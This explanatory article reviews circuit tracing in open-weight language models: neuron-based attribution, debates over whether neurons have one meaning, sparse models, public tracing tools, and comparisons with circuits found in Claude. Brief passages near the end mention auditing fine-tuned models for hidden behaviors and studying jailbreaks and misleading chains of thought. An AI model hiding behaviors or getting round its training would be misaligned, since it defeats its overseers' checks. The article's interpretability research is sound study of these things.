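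Open-weight models show the same spread. On Neuronpedia's *Qwen3.5-9B Base* page, the eight heads with the highest induction scores sit in six different layers. Lorsa can separate behaviors that are mixed together within one layer, but a behavior that the model builds up over several layers will still appear as several units. Jermyn and colleagues found signs that such behaviors are common. A sparse autoencoder trained jointly on the heads of layers 4 and 10 needed about half as many active features as two separate ones with the same error.

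*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains the model further to make its attention sparse. This changes the weights, so a simple circuit in the new model may be a product of the training.

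## Can circuits be traced through a model's own neurons?

Transcoder features and Lorsa units come from extra training, which takes compute and can add structure that the original model doesn't have. Neurons are already part of the model, so anyone who can download the weights can trace circuits through them, using the same method for every model. Most researchers had ruled this out because they thought that single neurons mixed too many meanings to name and that any behavior would involve too many neurons. Since late 2025, several groups have argued that both assumptions are wrong.

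### Where to look inside the MLP

Arora and colleagues, most of them at the research organization Transluce, argue that neurons seem worse for tracing circuits than they are, partly because earlier studies chose a poor baseline. In Llama 3.1 8B, each MLP expands a residual stream vector of 4,096 numbers into 14,336 neuron activations, then compresses these into 4,096 outputs. Earlier circuit studies treated the outputs as neurons. But each output is a weighted sum of all 14,336 activations, so there is no particular reason for it to stand for anything. The activations are better candidates because the MLP applies its nonlinear function to each one separately. The circuits that Arora and colleagues built from activations were about one-hundredth the size of circuits built from outputs.

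Neurons in most recent models are also a little more complicated than the simple kind described earlier. They are gated, which means that each has two input patterns, g and u, and its activation is

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x), where SiLU(z) = z · s(z).

The function s rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so when g · x is well below zero, the first factor is close to zero and the neuron is off. When the gate is open, u · x determines the activation's size and sign. The neuron can therefore add its output vector to the residual stream on some inputs and subtract it on others. Researchers call the two signs the neuron's poles and often interpret them separately.

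### How the method scores a neuron

The scoring rule, called RelP, resembles the one for attribution graphs. Arora and colleagues run the model on a prompt, then treat every nonlinear step as multiplication by a constant. Attention and rescaling are frozen as before, and so is s(z) in every gate. If m is the log-odds between two answers, such as "are" and "is", the score of a neuron is

score = a × (change in m per unit of a),

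where the second factor comes from one backward pass through this linear version of the model. If there is a matching prompt with the opposite answer, the difference between the neuron's activations on the two prompts replaces a. A neuron with activation 2 on "The parents" and 0.5 on "The parent", and an effect of 0.4 per unit, gets a score of 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6.

A gated neuron's activation is the product of two factors, so giving each factor credit for the whole product counts it twice. If the factors are 2 and 3, the activation is 6 but the credits add up to 12. RelP halves the credits, so each factor gets 3 and the scores in every layer add up to the right total.

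The same formula gives the edge between two neurons if the later neuron's activation replaces m. The researchers also block the backward pass at every MLP in between, so that an edge shows only the direct effect of one neuron on another.

Tracing through neurons produces no error nodes, because it doesn't replace any part of the model with an imperfect copy. The drawback is that each constant holds only for one prompt. Two transcoder features at the same position have a fixed connection that researchers can read from the weights, but the strength of a connection between two neurons depends on how far the later neuron's gate is open.

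### How small the circuits are

The main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. There were four sentence templates, such as "The athlete that the managers" followed by "like" or "likes". For each template, Arora and colleagues ranked the neurons on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the top k, and set all the others to their average activation over the dataset. They then measured the result on 40 new pairs:

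faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with everything averaged) / (m in the full model − m with everything averaged).

If the full model's log-odds are 4, the circuit's are 3.6, and averaging everything gives 0, the faithfulness is 0.9. They also averaged the circuit itself and left the rest of the model alone. A complete circuit should then leave a score near 0 on the same scale. (This is a different measure from the completeness score of an attribution graph, where higher is better.)

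About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both measures, matching the circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons, and the method counts a neuron separately at each token position, so 200 is a tiny fraction. The improvement came partly from the scoring rule. The usual alternative, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several steps between two prompts. It needed ten backward passes and found larger circuits.

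The connections were less sparse. Starting with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, the researchers had to keep about 100,000 edges to get above 80% faithfulness, which is too many to read in a diagram.

For a harder example, they used a version of the Dallas question with the chat-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. The method returned 257 neurons, after the researchers had excluded 12 by hand from all their circuits. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, which matched the supernodes that Anthropic found in Claude 3.5 Haiku: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Multiplying a group's activations by a chosen factor between −4 and 4 changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states.

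They then tested one neuron in layer 23 on 50 questions of this type. Turning it down changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most of them, much as Yavuz's interventions changed "Scar" to "Simba". This is good evidence that the neuron helps the model take the second step. The six groups are weaker evidence of a match with Claude, because the researchers knew which groups they were looking for and the other 234 neurons have no place in the diagram.

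### Why transcoders won the earlier comparison

This result doesn't contradict the 2025 comparison by Ameisen and colleagues, though it may seem to. In that comparison, transcoders beat neurons whose weak activations were set to zero, but the two tests differ in three ways.

Whether circuits can be traced through neurons may depend partly on how the neurons are chosen. A moderately active neuron may decide the answer even when a strongly active one has no effect on it. Arora and colleagues ranked neurons by effect, and they point out that Ameisen and colleagues never ran their own tracing method on neurons.

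The tasks also differed. Ameisen and colleagues wanted to reproduce everything an MLP writes, on any text, while the agreement test only measures the difference between singular and plural. Neurons that signal "a verb comes next" activate about equally on every sentence of a template, so setting them to their average activation changes little and the circuit can leave them out. This probably makes the circuits look smaller than they would on varied text.

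Arora and colleagues compared neurons with sparse autoencoders. They compared neurons with transcoders only through case studies like the one about Dallas, in different models. The Jacobian study of Gemma 3 compared neurons and transcoders more directly, and its results favored neurons in late layers.

To measure sparsity over the whole model, Goodfire set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero on each run of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model that sends each token through only some of its MLP neurons (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*). The prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. If Llama 3.1 8B could do without the same fraction, it would still have about 36,000 active neurons per token, compared with 235 active features in Haiku's transcoder. So a neuron circuit can be small for one behavior even though the model uses far more neurons per token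 than a transcoder uses features.

### Whether a neuron has one job

Small circuits only help if people can tell what the neurons do. The strongest claim that they can is in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) by Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, which estimates from preliminary audits that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata also helped write the 2020 paper that made mixed neurons famous.

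The essay explains most apparent mixtures by what Cammarata calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron that detects one thing learns to detect related things during training. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The best-known mixed neuron, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and Cammarata says it detects V shapes. In this account, recursive generalization replaces superposition as the explanation, since the meanings in one neuron would be related instead of arbitrary.

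Cammarata's 2023 project at OpenAI found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but much of the jump to 90% comes from changes in the model, the tools and the criterion. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, makes the same point and quotes an observer who noticed that the most excited reactions came from outside the interpretability field. GPT-2 XL, the model from the 2023 project, allows a closer comparison. Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of 500 randomly sampled GPT-2 XL neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The sampling error is only about two percentage points, but how to judge "one main meaning" is a much larger source of uncertainty.

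Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the criterion is too loose and that several of Cammarata's examples still look like mixtures. In IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he calls the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". A person who looks hard enough can often find a link between two sets of examples after seeing them, so "V shape" may be the right answer or only a link of this kind. Cammarata got much better evidence than the link alone by testing it on other images. The neuron also responded to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes moved its activation in the opposite direction.

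Cammarata agrees that the percentage depends on the researcher's choices. One is how many weak activations to include, since these usually bring in more distant associations. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. Another is whether to count the same idiom in two languages as one thing.

### Four ways to judge the same neuron

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, from Anthropic's fellows program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report a result that sounds similar but measures something else. They looked at both the texts that activate each neuron and what the neuron adds to the residual stream, and found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

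In one of their examples, a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct adds "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its automatic description, written from the texts that activate it, doesn't mention John. The neuron therefore fails a test based on such descriptions, like the one in 2023. It easily passes by Shone and Dunlap's standard, since it adds one concept each time. Whether it passes by Cammarata's depends on whether adding "John" for two different Johns counts as one job or two.

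Tigges and colleagues use another method. They trace which earlier units drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, then cluster these small circuits into "modes". The John neuron might well have two, because different text has to trigger it in each case. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, they found that most neurons have either a single mode or one with by far the largest effect, but that some are genuinely polysemantic.

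Shone and Dunlap's criterion is the most relevant to circuit tracing because each graph covers one prompt, and a researcher needs to know what the neuron contributed on that prompt. They also found that a neuron's output vector keeps roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers, which makes it easier to group neurons from different layers. But they found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of these neurons represent something related to the fact.

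Tigges and colleagues addressed the objection about after-the-fact explanations by having AI agents write descriptions of neurons and testing whether these predict when the neurons fire. Given only a neuron's description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage. But the comparison passages were random text, which makes the test fairly easy. If a neuron fired on 1 passage in 100, and the model were right 95% of the time both when the neuron fired and when it didn't, only 16% of the passages the model picked out would activate the neuron.

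In a second, harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from its description. This undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. They also used the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Together, these tests are better evidence than a percentage of "clean" neurons, though they show less about weak activations, which the descriptions predict less well.

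Nanda also worries, according to the Hindustan Times, that even if each neuron is readable, a model could combine readable neurons to represent something that none of them represents alone. These results don't address that. Circuit tracing is meant to find such combinations, and a count of 257 neurons for one question about Texas suggests that it will still take a lot of work. Arora and colleagues listed the number of neurons as their first limitation and later built the grouping system ADAG to deal with it.

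The choice of text may also matter. In the LessWrong post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) asks for tests on jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. testingthewaters also notes that nobody outside the labs knows whether the results hold for the labs' non-public architectures, but expects at least some of them to transfer.

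### Comparing neurons between models

Researchers can trace circuits through the neurons of any open-weight model, but neuron numbers don't match between separately trained models. For example, neuron 8079 in layer 23 of Llama has no particular relation to the neuron with the same number in Qwen. Researchers can only compare what groups of neurons do, as Arora and colleagues did in the Dallas example.

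Fine-tuned versions of one model are an exception, because fine-tuning starts from the same neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared each neuron before and after fine-tuning, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviors that the fine-tuning had added. It also found that neurons in open-weight models detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than trained classifiers.

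### Training a model to have small circuits

Another approach is to make the circuits small during training. In November 2025, OpenAI researchers led by Leo Gao published transformers in which most of the weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. The sparse transformer of Korznikov and colleagues instead limited how many neurons could be active at once.

This shrinks circuits because it removes most direct connections between neurons. Suppose the residual stream has 1,000 entries, or channels. In an ordinary model, every neuron reads from and writes to all of them, so any earlier neuron can directly affect any later one. If each neuron instead reads from only 10 channels and writes to only 10, chosen at random, an earlier neuron writes to an average of 10 × 10 / 1,000 = 0.1 of the channels a later neuron reads from. About nine in ten pairs then have no direct connection,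 and the researcher can ignore them without any attribution method.

Neuronpedia has offered a viewer for one of these models since April 2026. Lin and colleagues describe an MLP neuron that activates most negatively on Python's built-in function "sorted" and most positively on the keyword "for". The viewer therefore labels the two signs separately. A related project, Weightpedia, tries to explain individual weights. Its researchers set one weight to zero, measure how much the predictions change across many samples, and aim to write a short program that predicts when that weight matters. Few people would try this in an ordinary model, which has billions of nonzero weights.

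OpenAI trained the model only on Python code, and Lin and colleagues had to simplify their sample code because the usual comments, variable names and strings contained words missing from its training data. They also warn that the release has not been fully validated.

A weight-sparse model is a new model with its own weights. If it closes a Python bracket with a circuit of a few neurons, this shows that such a circuit is enough for the task, but an existing dense model may do the task differently. To use the sparse model to explain Llama or Qwen, a researcher would have to match the two models' internal activations and check that interventions have the same effects in both. That requires access to both models' weights, so it can't be done with a closed model.

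## What has circuit tracing found in open-weight models?

When Anthropic published its first attribution graphs in 2025, outsiders had no code to make their own. The *circuit-tracer* library, released on May 29 of that year, makes them for open-weight models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) credits the library to Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, two participants in its fellows program. Decode Research, the group behind Neuronpedia, built a website version that requires no programming. EleutherAI independently released a second library, Attribute, and Goodfire wrote its own version for internal use.

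### Which models the tools cover

Earlier open-source code for tracing circuits of features worked on models of up to about 2 billion parameters and required users to prepare a dataset and a measure of the behavior. circuit-tracer needs only a single prompt, and Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues tested it on models with up to 14 billion parameters. Transcoders often take up much more memory than the model they explain, so the library keeps their decoders on disk until they are needed. This lets Gemma 2 2B run on a GPU with 15 gigabytes of memory, which Google offers for free through Colab. Larger models need up to 40 gigabytes.

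The library started with Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. PyPI now lists models of up to 27 billion parameters, though the Gemma 3 family, which includes the largest, requires a slower and still experimental part of the library. The Neuronpedia website covers fewer models. It draws graphs on request for Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B, and graphs with attention units for Qwen3-1.7B. Users can change the activation of a feature or supernode and see how the answer changes, and they can upload graphs made with other tools.

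Most published findings come from the smaller models in this range, which limits what there is to find, since a model has a circuit for a task only if it can do the task. Lindsey and colleagues say that the behaviors in the first open-model graphs were often less exciting than those in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Many of these graphs repeated Anthropic's examples, such as two-step questions. The findings below were made first in open models, and some have much more evidence than others.

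| Behavior | Model | Text behind the finding | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a reading of an ambiguous sentence | Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B | 48 sentences to find the features, about 15,900 to test them in Pythia | Yes, with random features as a control |
| Completing a range of years | GPT-2 small | 1 prompt to choose the features, about 100 to interpret them | None |
| Answering from an image | Gemma 3 4B | Single images | Yes, but without success rates |
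| Making a mistake in a chain of reasoning | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | About 291,000 reasoning steps | Two single cases |

### Ambiguous sentences

The fragment "After the politician signed the bill" has two readings. Most readers assume the politician signed the bill and expect a comma next. But the sentence could also continue "was sent to the printers", which makes "the bill" the subject of a new clause. Linguists call sentences like this garden-path sentences because readers follow one structure until a later word rules it out.

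Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, looked for the features that make a model favor one reading of an ambiguous sentence fragment. They studied Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B with sparse autoencoders, since their work came before circuit-tracer. For one type of fragment, they compared the probability of a comma with the probability of "was", then estimated how much setting each feature to zero would change the difference. Another type of fragment, such as "The guitarist knew the song", can end with a period or continue with "was".

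In Pythia, Hanna and Mueller found 65 important features for the "signed" type and 155 for the "knew" type, and labeled all of them by hand. Most features in the early layers detect single words, such as "the". Several in the later layers track grammar. One is active at the end of a subordinate clause, which separates the two readings because the clause ends at "bill" in one and at "signed" in the other. Others are active on subjects or objects.

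To test these labels, the researchers tried to force the less likely reading of the "signed" fragments. They turned the subject features up and the object features off at the last noun, and turned the clause-end features up at the verb and off at the noun. This made "was" more likely than a period in Pythia's predictions. The opposite change made a period the more likely continuation of "The guitarist knew the song", where it had been "was". Changing the same number of random features had no effect.

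The features were found using only 24 sentences of each type, but the same interventions also reversed Pythia's preferences on a benchmark with about 7,950 sentences of each type. This is good evidence that the features do what their labels describe, at least in one very small model.

The labeled features are still only part of the mechanism. On a faithfulness scale like the one for neuron circuits, where 1 is a perfect match, the Pythia circuits scored 0.20 and 3.48, and the Gemma circuits scored 0.07 and 0.23. The circuit that scored 3.48 favored one reading about three and a half times as strongly as the full model, probably because it lacks features that favor the other reading. Getting close to 1 took many hundreds of features in Pythia and over a thousand in Gemma, too many to label by hand.

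Pythia also represents both readings at once. On both types of fragment, more than half the features for each reading were active. People sometimes hold on to the wrong reading even after the sentence has ruled it out. Given "The boy fed the chicken smiled", they often answer yes to "Did the boy feed the chicken?", although someone else fed the boy. Gemma answered such questions correctly 83% of the time for one type of sentence and 71% for the other. Pythia was right 50% of the time, because it often gave the same answer whatever the question.

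Gemma's circuits for reading and for answering these questions had almost no features in common (0% overlap for one type and 0.2% for the other), and changing the grammar features it used while reading hardly affected the accuracy of its answers. Many of the most important features in the answering circuit promoted "Yes" or "No", and the ones for "Yes" were often active on phrases like "Certainly" and "Of course". So even within one model, a well-tested circuit for one task may explain little about how the model does a closely related one.

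Lindsey and colleagues report similar features for subjects and for tokens that end a clause in transcoder graphs of Llama 3.2 1B. Changing these features altered how the model continued "Because the suspect changed the file". They give no numbers for Llama, and they credit the finding to Hanna and Mueller, whose paper covers only Pythia and Gemma.

### "Greater than" in GPT-2

A circuit already found by another method is a useful test for transcoders. GPT-2 small can complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. In 2023, Hanna and two others traced this to a group of MLP neurons that together suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones.

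Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* repeated the study with a cross-layer transcoder of about 590,000 features. The researchers drew one graph, for the 1711 prompt, and took the 16 features that contributed most to each of the ten likeliest answers. They then ran the same sentence with about 100 different starting years and calculated which answers each feature promoted:

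| Feature | Starting years on which it has an effect | Answers it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| 425104 | Nearly all | Above 12, and most strongly above 60 |
| 461858 | 06 to 14 | About 10 to 30 |
| 349410 | 11 only | Around 11 |
| 402486 | Below 27 | Below about 27 |
| 399423 | Odd years | Even years |

None of these features compares two years the way the 2023 neurons do. Feature 425104 would promote 62 even after a starting year of 90. Feature 402486 promotes small numbers, which is wrong for this task. Feature 399423 also responds to the "and" in "pros and cons", so it may represent opposites in general, including odd and even. If GPT-2 works this way, it compares the years only by adding up the contributions of many rough rules.

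Some of the difference probably comes from how the two studies chose their units. The 2023 study pooled results from many prompts, which favors units that are useful for every year. Feature 461858 affects only 9 of the 100 possible starting years, so its average effect can't exceed 9% of its peak. A unit with half that peak but the same effect on every year would have an average effect more than five times as high. Goodfire chose its features on the 1711 prompt, where a feature for years near 11 is bound to rank high. The researchers suspect that pooling over prompts would give a cleaner circuit, more like the 2023 one.

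Another possible cause is the transcoder's training, which tends to split general concepts into narrow ones. The same question comes up with rhymes. To find a word that rhymes with "bent", models seem to combine features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es" with features for the rhyme itself. Lindsey and colleagues don't know whether the models use this mixture of rules or whether the transcoder has broken up a single rule.

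Goodfire didn't report any interventions, so the study can't show which description fits GPT-2 better. It does show that the usual way of labeling features, by reading the texts that activate them most strongly, can mislead. Feature 425104's effect on the answer barely depends on the starting year, but someone who read only those texts would conclude that it compares years. The texts are lists of dates, and the feature is most active just before a later date, even when that date is in Roman numerals.

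### Images and text in Gemma 3

The open-weight model Gemma 3 4B accepts images as well as text. A separate image encoder turns each picture into 256 tokens, which the language model processes along with the words. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, by a team mostly at the University of Illinois, presents attribution graphs for this model. Transcoders trained on text alone gave worse reconstructions than those trained on text and images together, especially in the middle layers.

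The main difficulty was labeling features, because an image token, unlike a word, has no obvious meaning. The team mapped which parts of a picture the image encoder attended to, and collected 20 to 100 similar pictures for each graph to see which ones activated each feature. Adding 30 photos of sea otters made the features in the sea otter graph much clearer. Drawing a graph took 20 minutes on one H100, while computing when its roughly 1,000 features were active took 20 hours.

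In the lower layers, most features responded to either images or words. From around layer 20, some represented a concept in both forms, such as a picture of Mars and the word "Mars". The researchers tested this with the prompt "This is the planet" and a picture of Mars. They suppressed the visual Mars features in the middle layers and activated the Earth features from a second graph. The later features and the answer then switched to Earth. The Mars graph also contained features for space shuttles, although the picture showed no spacecraft.

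One graph traces a common mistake, in which Gemma was shown a hand with six fingers and answered that there were five. It scored "6" no higher than unrelated digits such as 7 and 1. In the graph, a visual feature for hands led to features for the number five and then to the answer, with no feature for six. This suggests that the model recognized a hand and gave the usual number of fingers without counting.

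It's not clear where the mistake began. The graph starts at the 256 image tokens, so it can't show whether the image encoder passed on the number of fingers. The researchers lean towards blaming the encoder, because Gemma can represent some counts: another graph had features for groups of three objects. But the "six" feature could also be missing because the transcoder never learned one.

These findings are less certain than the ones about ambiguous sentences. Each comes from one or two images, and the researchers judged the interventions by eye and reported no success rates. They also ran the interventions on the model with its MLPs replaced by transcoders, which tests the replacement model more than the original. The per-layer transcoders often had many near-duplicate features for the same part of an image, which makes the graphs harder to read.

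### Spotting faulty reasoning steps

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps a model writes out to reach an answer. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) tested whether a step's attribution graph shows that the step is wrong. They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and trained their own transcoders on 10 billion tokens.

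For each step, the researchers drew a graph at the last token, pruned it, and reduced it to a list of numbers. These included the number of active features in each layer, their average and highest activation, their influence on the output, how densely the nodes were connected, and the shortest path from the prompt to the output. The researchers then trained an ordinary classifier to predict from this list whether the step was wrong. They didn't need labels for the features, so they could apply the method to hundreds of thousands of steps.

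The tests used three kinds of problems: true-or-false expressions, arithmetic expressions, and grade-school word problems from the GSM8K benchmark. The scores below are the chance, in percent, that the classifier rates a randomly chosen wrong step as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing would score 50.

| Test problems | Best method without graphs | Trained on the same kind of problem | Trained on all three kinds | Best result when trained on one other kind |
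|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false | 58.8 | 75.9 | 65.2 | 61.6 |
| Arithmetic | 76.5 | 92.5 | 90.5 | 69.6 |
| Word problems | 62.6 | 70.2 | 70.6 | 57.0 |

The graphs contain information about errors that the other methods missed. But a classifier trained on one kind of problem did poorly on the others. The one trained on word problems scored 45.8 on true-or-false expressions, which is worse than guessing. Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors look different in different tasks. If so, there is no general sign of faulty reasoning, and a classifier needs training examples from the task it will check.

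Most of the useful information came from the nodes, and less from their connections. On arithmetic, the score fell from 92.5 to 88.3 when the researchers left out the nodes' activations and influences, but only to 90.9 when they left out density, path lengths and the other measures of the graph's shape.

Even the best score is too low for practical use. Only 1.2% of the arithmetic steps were wrong, and a threshold that catches 95% of them would also flag 37% of the correct steps. Out of 10,000 steps, it would flag about 114 wrong ones and 3,660 correct ones, so only 3% of the flagged steps would be wrong. Zhao and colleagues also say that the method takes too much computation for routine checking and present it as a way to study errors.

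The labels for the word problems are less reliable than the others because they came only from a larger Llama model. For the first two tasks, the researchers kept a label only if that model and a program agreed on it. On about 700 steps from those two tasks, the model agreed with human raters 84% of the time, and the raters agreed with each other 87% of the time. Mistaken labels may account for part of the low score on word problems.

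In two cases, the researchers used a graph to correct an error. When asked to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model added 5 and 9 correctly but then multiplied 7 by 14 instead of adding the other 7 first. The classifier flagged this step, and the researchers found an unusually active multiplication feature in the last layer. When they set it to zero and let the model continue from that point, it wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the right answer, 147. In the other case, strengthening a multiplication feature changed the model's answer to −(5 + 4 × 9) from −42 to the correct −41.

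These cases show that the features affect which operation the model writes next, but they are weak evidence that the classifier had found the cause of the errors. A feature in the last layer acts almost directly on the output, so turning off a multiplication feature there does little more than make the word "Multiply" less likely. The error might have started earlier in the graph. Two successes are also too few to show how often this kind of repair works.

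### Why a reasoning model writes "Wait"

Zhao and colleagues avoided models trained to reason at length because these often change direction, which makes the graphs hard to follow. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) studies one such change of direction by comparing a reasoning model with the base model it came from. It trains features, called transcoder adapters, to capture what the reasoning training changed in the MLPs, and keeps the base model's MLPs in place for everything else.

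With the adapter in place, they had the model answer a competition problem about number bases and drew a graph for the point where it wrote "Wait" and started to reconsider. The largest contributions came from adapter features that promote words for backtracking. The graph covers one moment in one response, so it shows that these features can produce "Wait" but not that they usually do.

In a broader comparison across many features, a language model sorted the units into categories by what they respond to. The proportions were similar for the neurons of the base model and the reasoning model, but a larger share of the adapter's features were for reasoning or particular subjects. This suggests that the reasoning training changed only a small part of the computation. Graphs of the adapter features are therefore a more efficient way to study reasoning than graphs of the whole model.

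### Larger models and safety

The findings above all come from models with at most 8 billion parameters, except possibly those from the reasoning model. For larger models, researchers have relied more on neurons. Goodfire's two neuron studies used Qwen models with 32 and 35 billion parameters, but neither produced a circuit as detailed as the one for ambiguous sentences.

Safety-relevant behavior is a bigger gap. Anthropic has published graphs of refusals, jailbreaks and misleading chains of thought in Claude, but in November 2025 Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues wrote that nobody had used circuits to study any of these systematically. Most of what such a study needs now exists. McDougall and colleagues have released transcoders for the chat version of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, and Neuronpedia has a demo of the model's safety-relevant features.

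A systematic study would need graphs for many prompts, including prompts written to get around the model's training. Error nodes are likely to make those graphs harder to interpret, as they did with the scrambled request that Claude refused. Finding refusal features in Gemma 3 is therefore easier than showing what activates them during an attack.

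## Which circuits found in Claude also appear in open-weight models?

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traces ten behaviors of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Outsiders can't rerun those experiments, but they can give an open-weight model a similar task, trace it, and compare the results. A match can mean that two graphs contain the same steps, that the same intervention changes both answers in the same way, or that the steps happen at the same place in the text. Few comparisons cover all three. Researchers who trace open models have usually read about Claude first, so they know which steps to look for and may miss different ones.

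### Two-step questions

Haiku's graph for "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" runs from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "say Austin". It also has positive edges directly from "Dallas" features to "Austin" features. To test the Texas step, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues drew a second graph with Oakland in place of Dallas and found its California features. They then suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones on the Dallas prompt, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". Swapping in a place that isn't a US state sometimes took a stronger intervention.

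Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues made the same swap in Gemma 2 2B, using a cross-layer transcoder with 2.5 million features. They multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to 10 times their original value. The probability of "Austin" fell from 0.441 to 0.087. The probability of "Sacramento", which had not been among the five most likely answers, rose from at most 0.036 to 0.303. In the five-group study of open models, Lindsey and colleagues also found the shortcut from Dallas to Austin in Gemma's graph.

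This is the best-supported match between Claude and an open model. Birardi and Paulo's swaps between other pairs of states add to the evidence for Gemma, and the neuron groups in Llama 3.1 8B correspond to the same steps. But the diagrams don't show how much each path contributes to the answer. One model could get most of its answer through Texas and another mostly through the shortcut, and both diagrams would have the same arrows. Comparing edge weights wouldn't fully settle this, because the weights also depend on the transcoders, which differ between the two models.

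### Antonyms in several languages

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The three attribution graphs share a core in which features for "antonym" and "small" lead to features for "large", while separate features track the language and select the right word. Of the 27 features in this core, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three graphs after pruning, so comparing only the pruned graphs understates the overlap.

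The researchers could separately change the operation, the word it applied to, and the language. When they replaced the antonym features with synonym features from an English prompt, Haiku gave a synonym in whichever language the prompt used. Replacing the "small" features with "hot" features produced the opposite of "hot" in each language, and replacing the language features changed the language of the answer. The synonym swap needed about six times the normal activation, although the answer began to change at about four times.

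For Gemma 2 2B, the evidence mainly covers the language part. The five-group study includes a graph for the French version of the prompt. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues tested a different prompt in Spanish, "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" ("Fact: Michael Jordan plays"), which Gemma continued in Spanish with "baloncesto en la NBA". When they set the Spanish features to −2 times their normal value, Gemma continued in English with "basket for the Boston Celtics". The language changed as expected, but Jordan never played for Boston, so this one sampled sentence doesn't show that the intervention left everything else intact. They also only suppressed Spanish, while the Haiku experiment replaced one language with another.

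*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* makes a more controlled comparison. The paper trains small models of two sizes on four mixtures of languages, plus a model without English, and then trains a transcoder for each. It finds late layers that use features in the early layers to identify the language. Haiku's graphs also have language features in the first few layers.

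Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues expected the sharing of features between languages to depend on model size. They translated paragraphs into French and Chinese and, for each pair of languages, divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in at least one. Haiku had more overlap than a smaller Anthropic model, especially between languages with different writing systems. An open model with 2 billion parameters may therefore have the same kind of circuit as Haiku but share less of it between languages.

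### Addition

Haiku adds 36 and 59 along the two paths described earlier. The first gives an approximate sum of 92, and the second, through a "6 + 9" feature, gives a last digit of 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

The "6 + 9" feature is also active in text that contains no written sum, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the "6 + 9" feature with a "9 + 9" feature, Haiku wrote 1998 instead. This shows that the feature does part of the arithmetic and doesn't only label a kind of math problem.

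Studies of open models describe addition in two ways. In 2024, Yaniv Nikankin and others traced arithmetic in models such as Llama 3 8B to a small set of neurons that each follow a simple rule, such as activating when the result falls within a certain range. This fits Haiku's graph well. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found the helix mentioned earlier in several open models, and it sounds like a different mechanism.

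The two descriptions may be less different than they sound, because a transcoder can turn a circle into a lookup table. Suppose a model places each last digit d on a circle at an angle of 36° × d. To add 6 and 9, it adds 216° and 324° to get 540°, which is the same direction as 180°, the angle for 5. (A helix adds a further coordinate that grows with the size of the number.) In coordinates, the digit d is the vector

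v(d) = (cos 36°d, sin 36°d).

Suppose a transcoder feature has v(6) as its encoder vector. Its dot product is 1 for the digit 6 and cos 36° = 0.81 for 5 and 7, so with a threshold of 0.9 the feature is active only for numbers that end in 6. Ten such features can describe every digit, with one active at a time. Features for the two coordinates would usually both be active, because most digits have a nonzero value on each. Training penalizes active features, so it favors the ten separate digits, and the graph would contain "ends in 6" even though the model was using a circle.

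The helix in open models and the lookup table in Claude could be the same mechanism studied with two methods. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted curves to activations from many numbers at once, while an attribution graph describes how the model computes one sum. Haiku might also have a helix, but only Anthropic can check.

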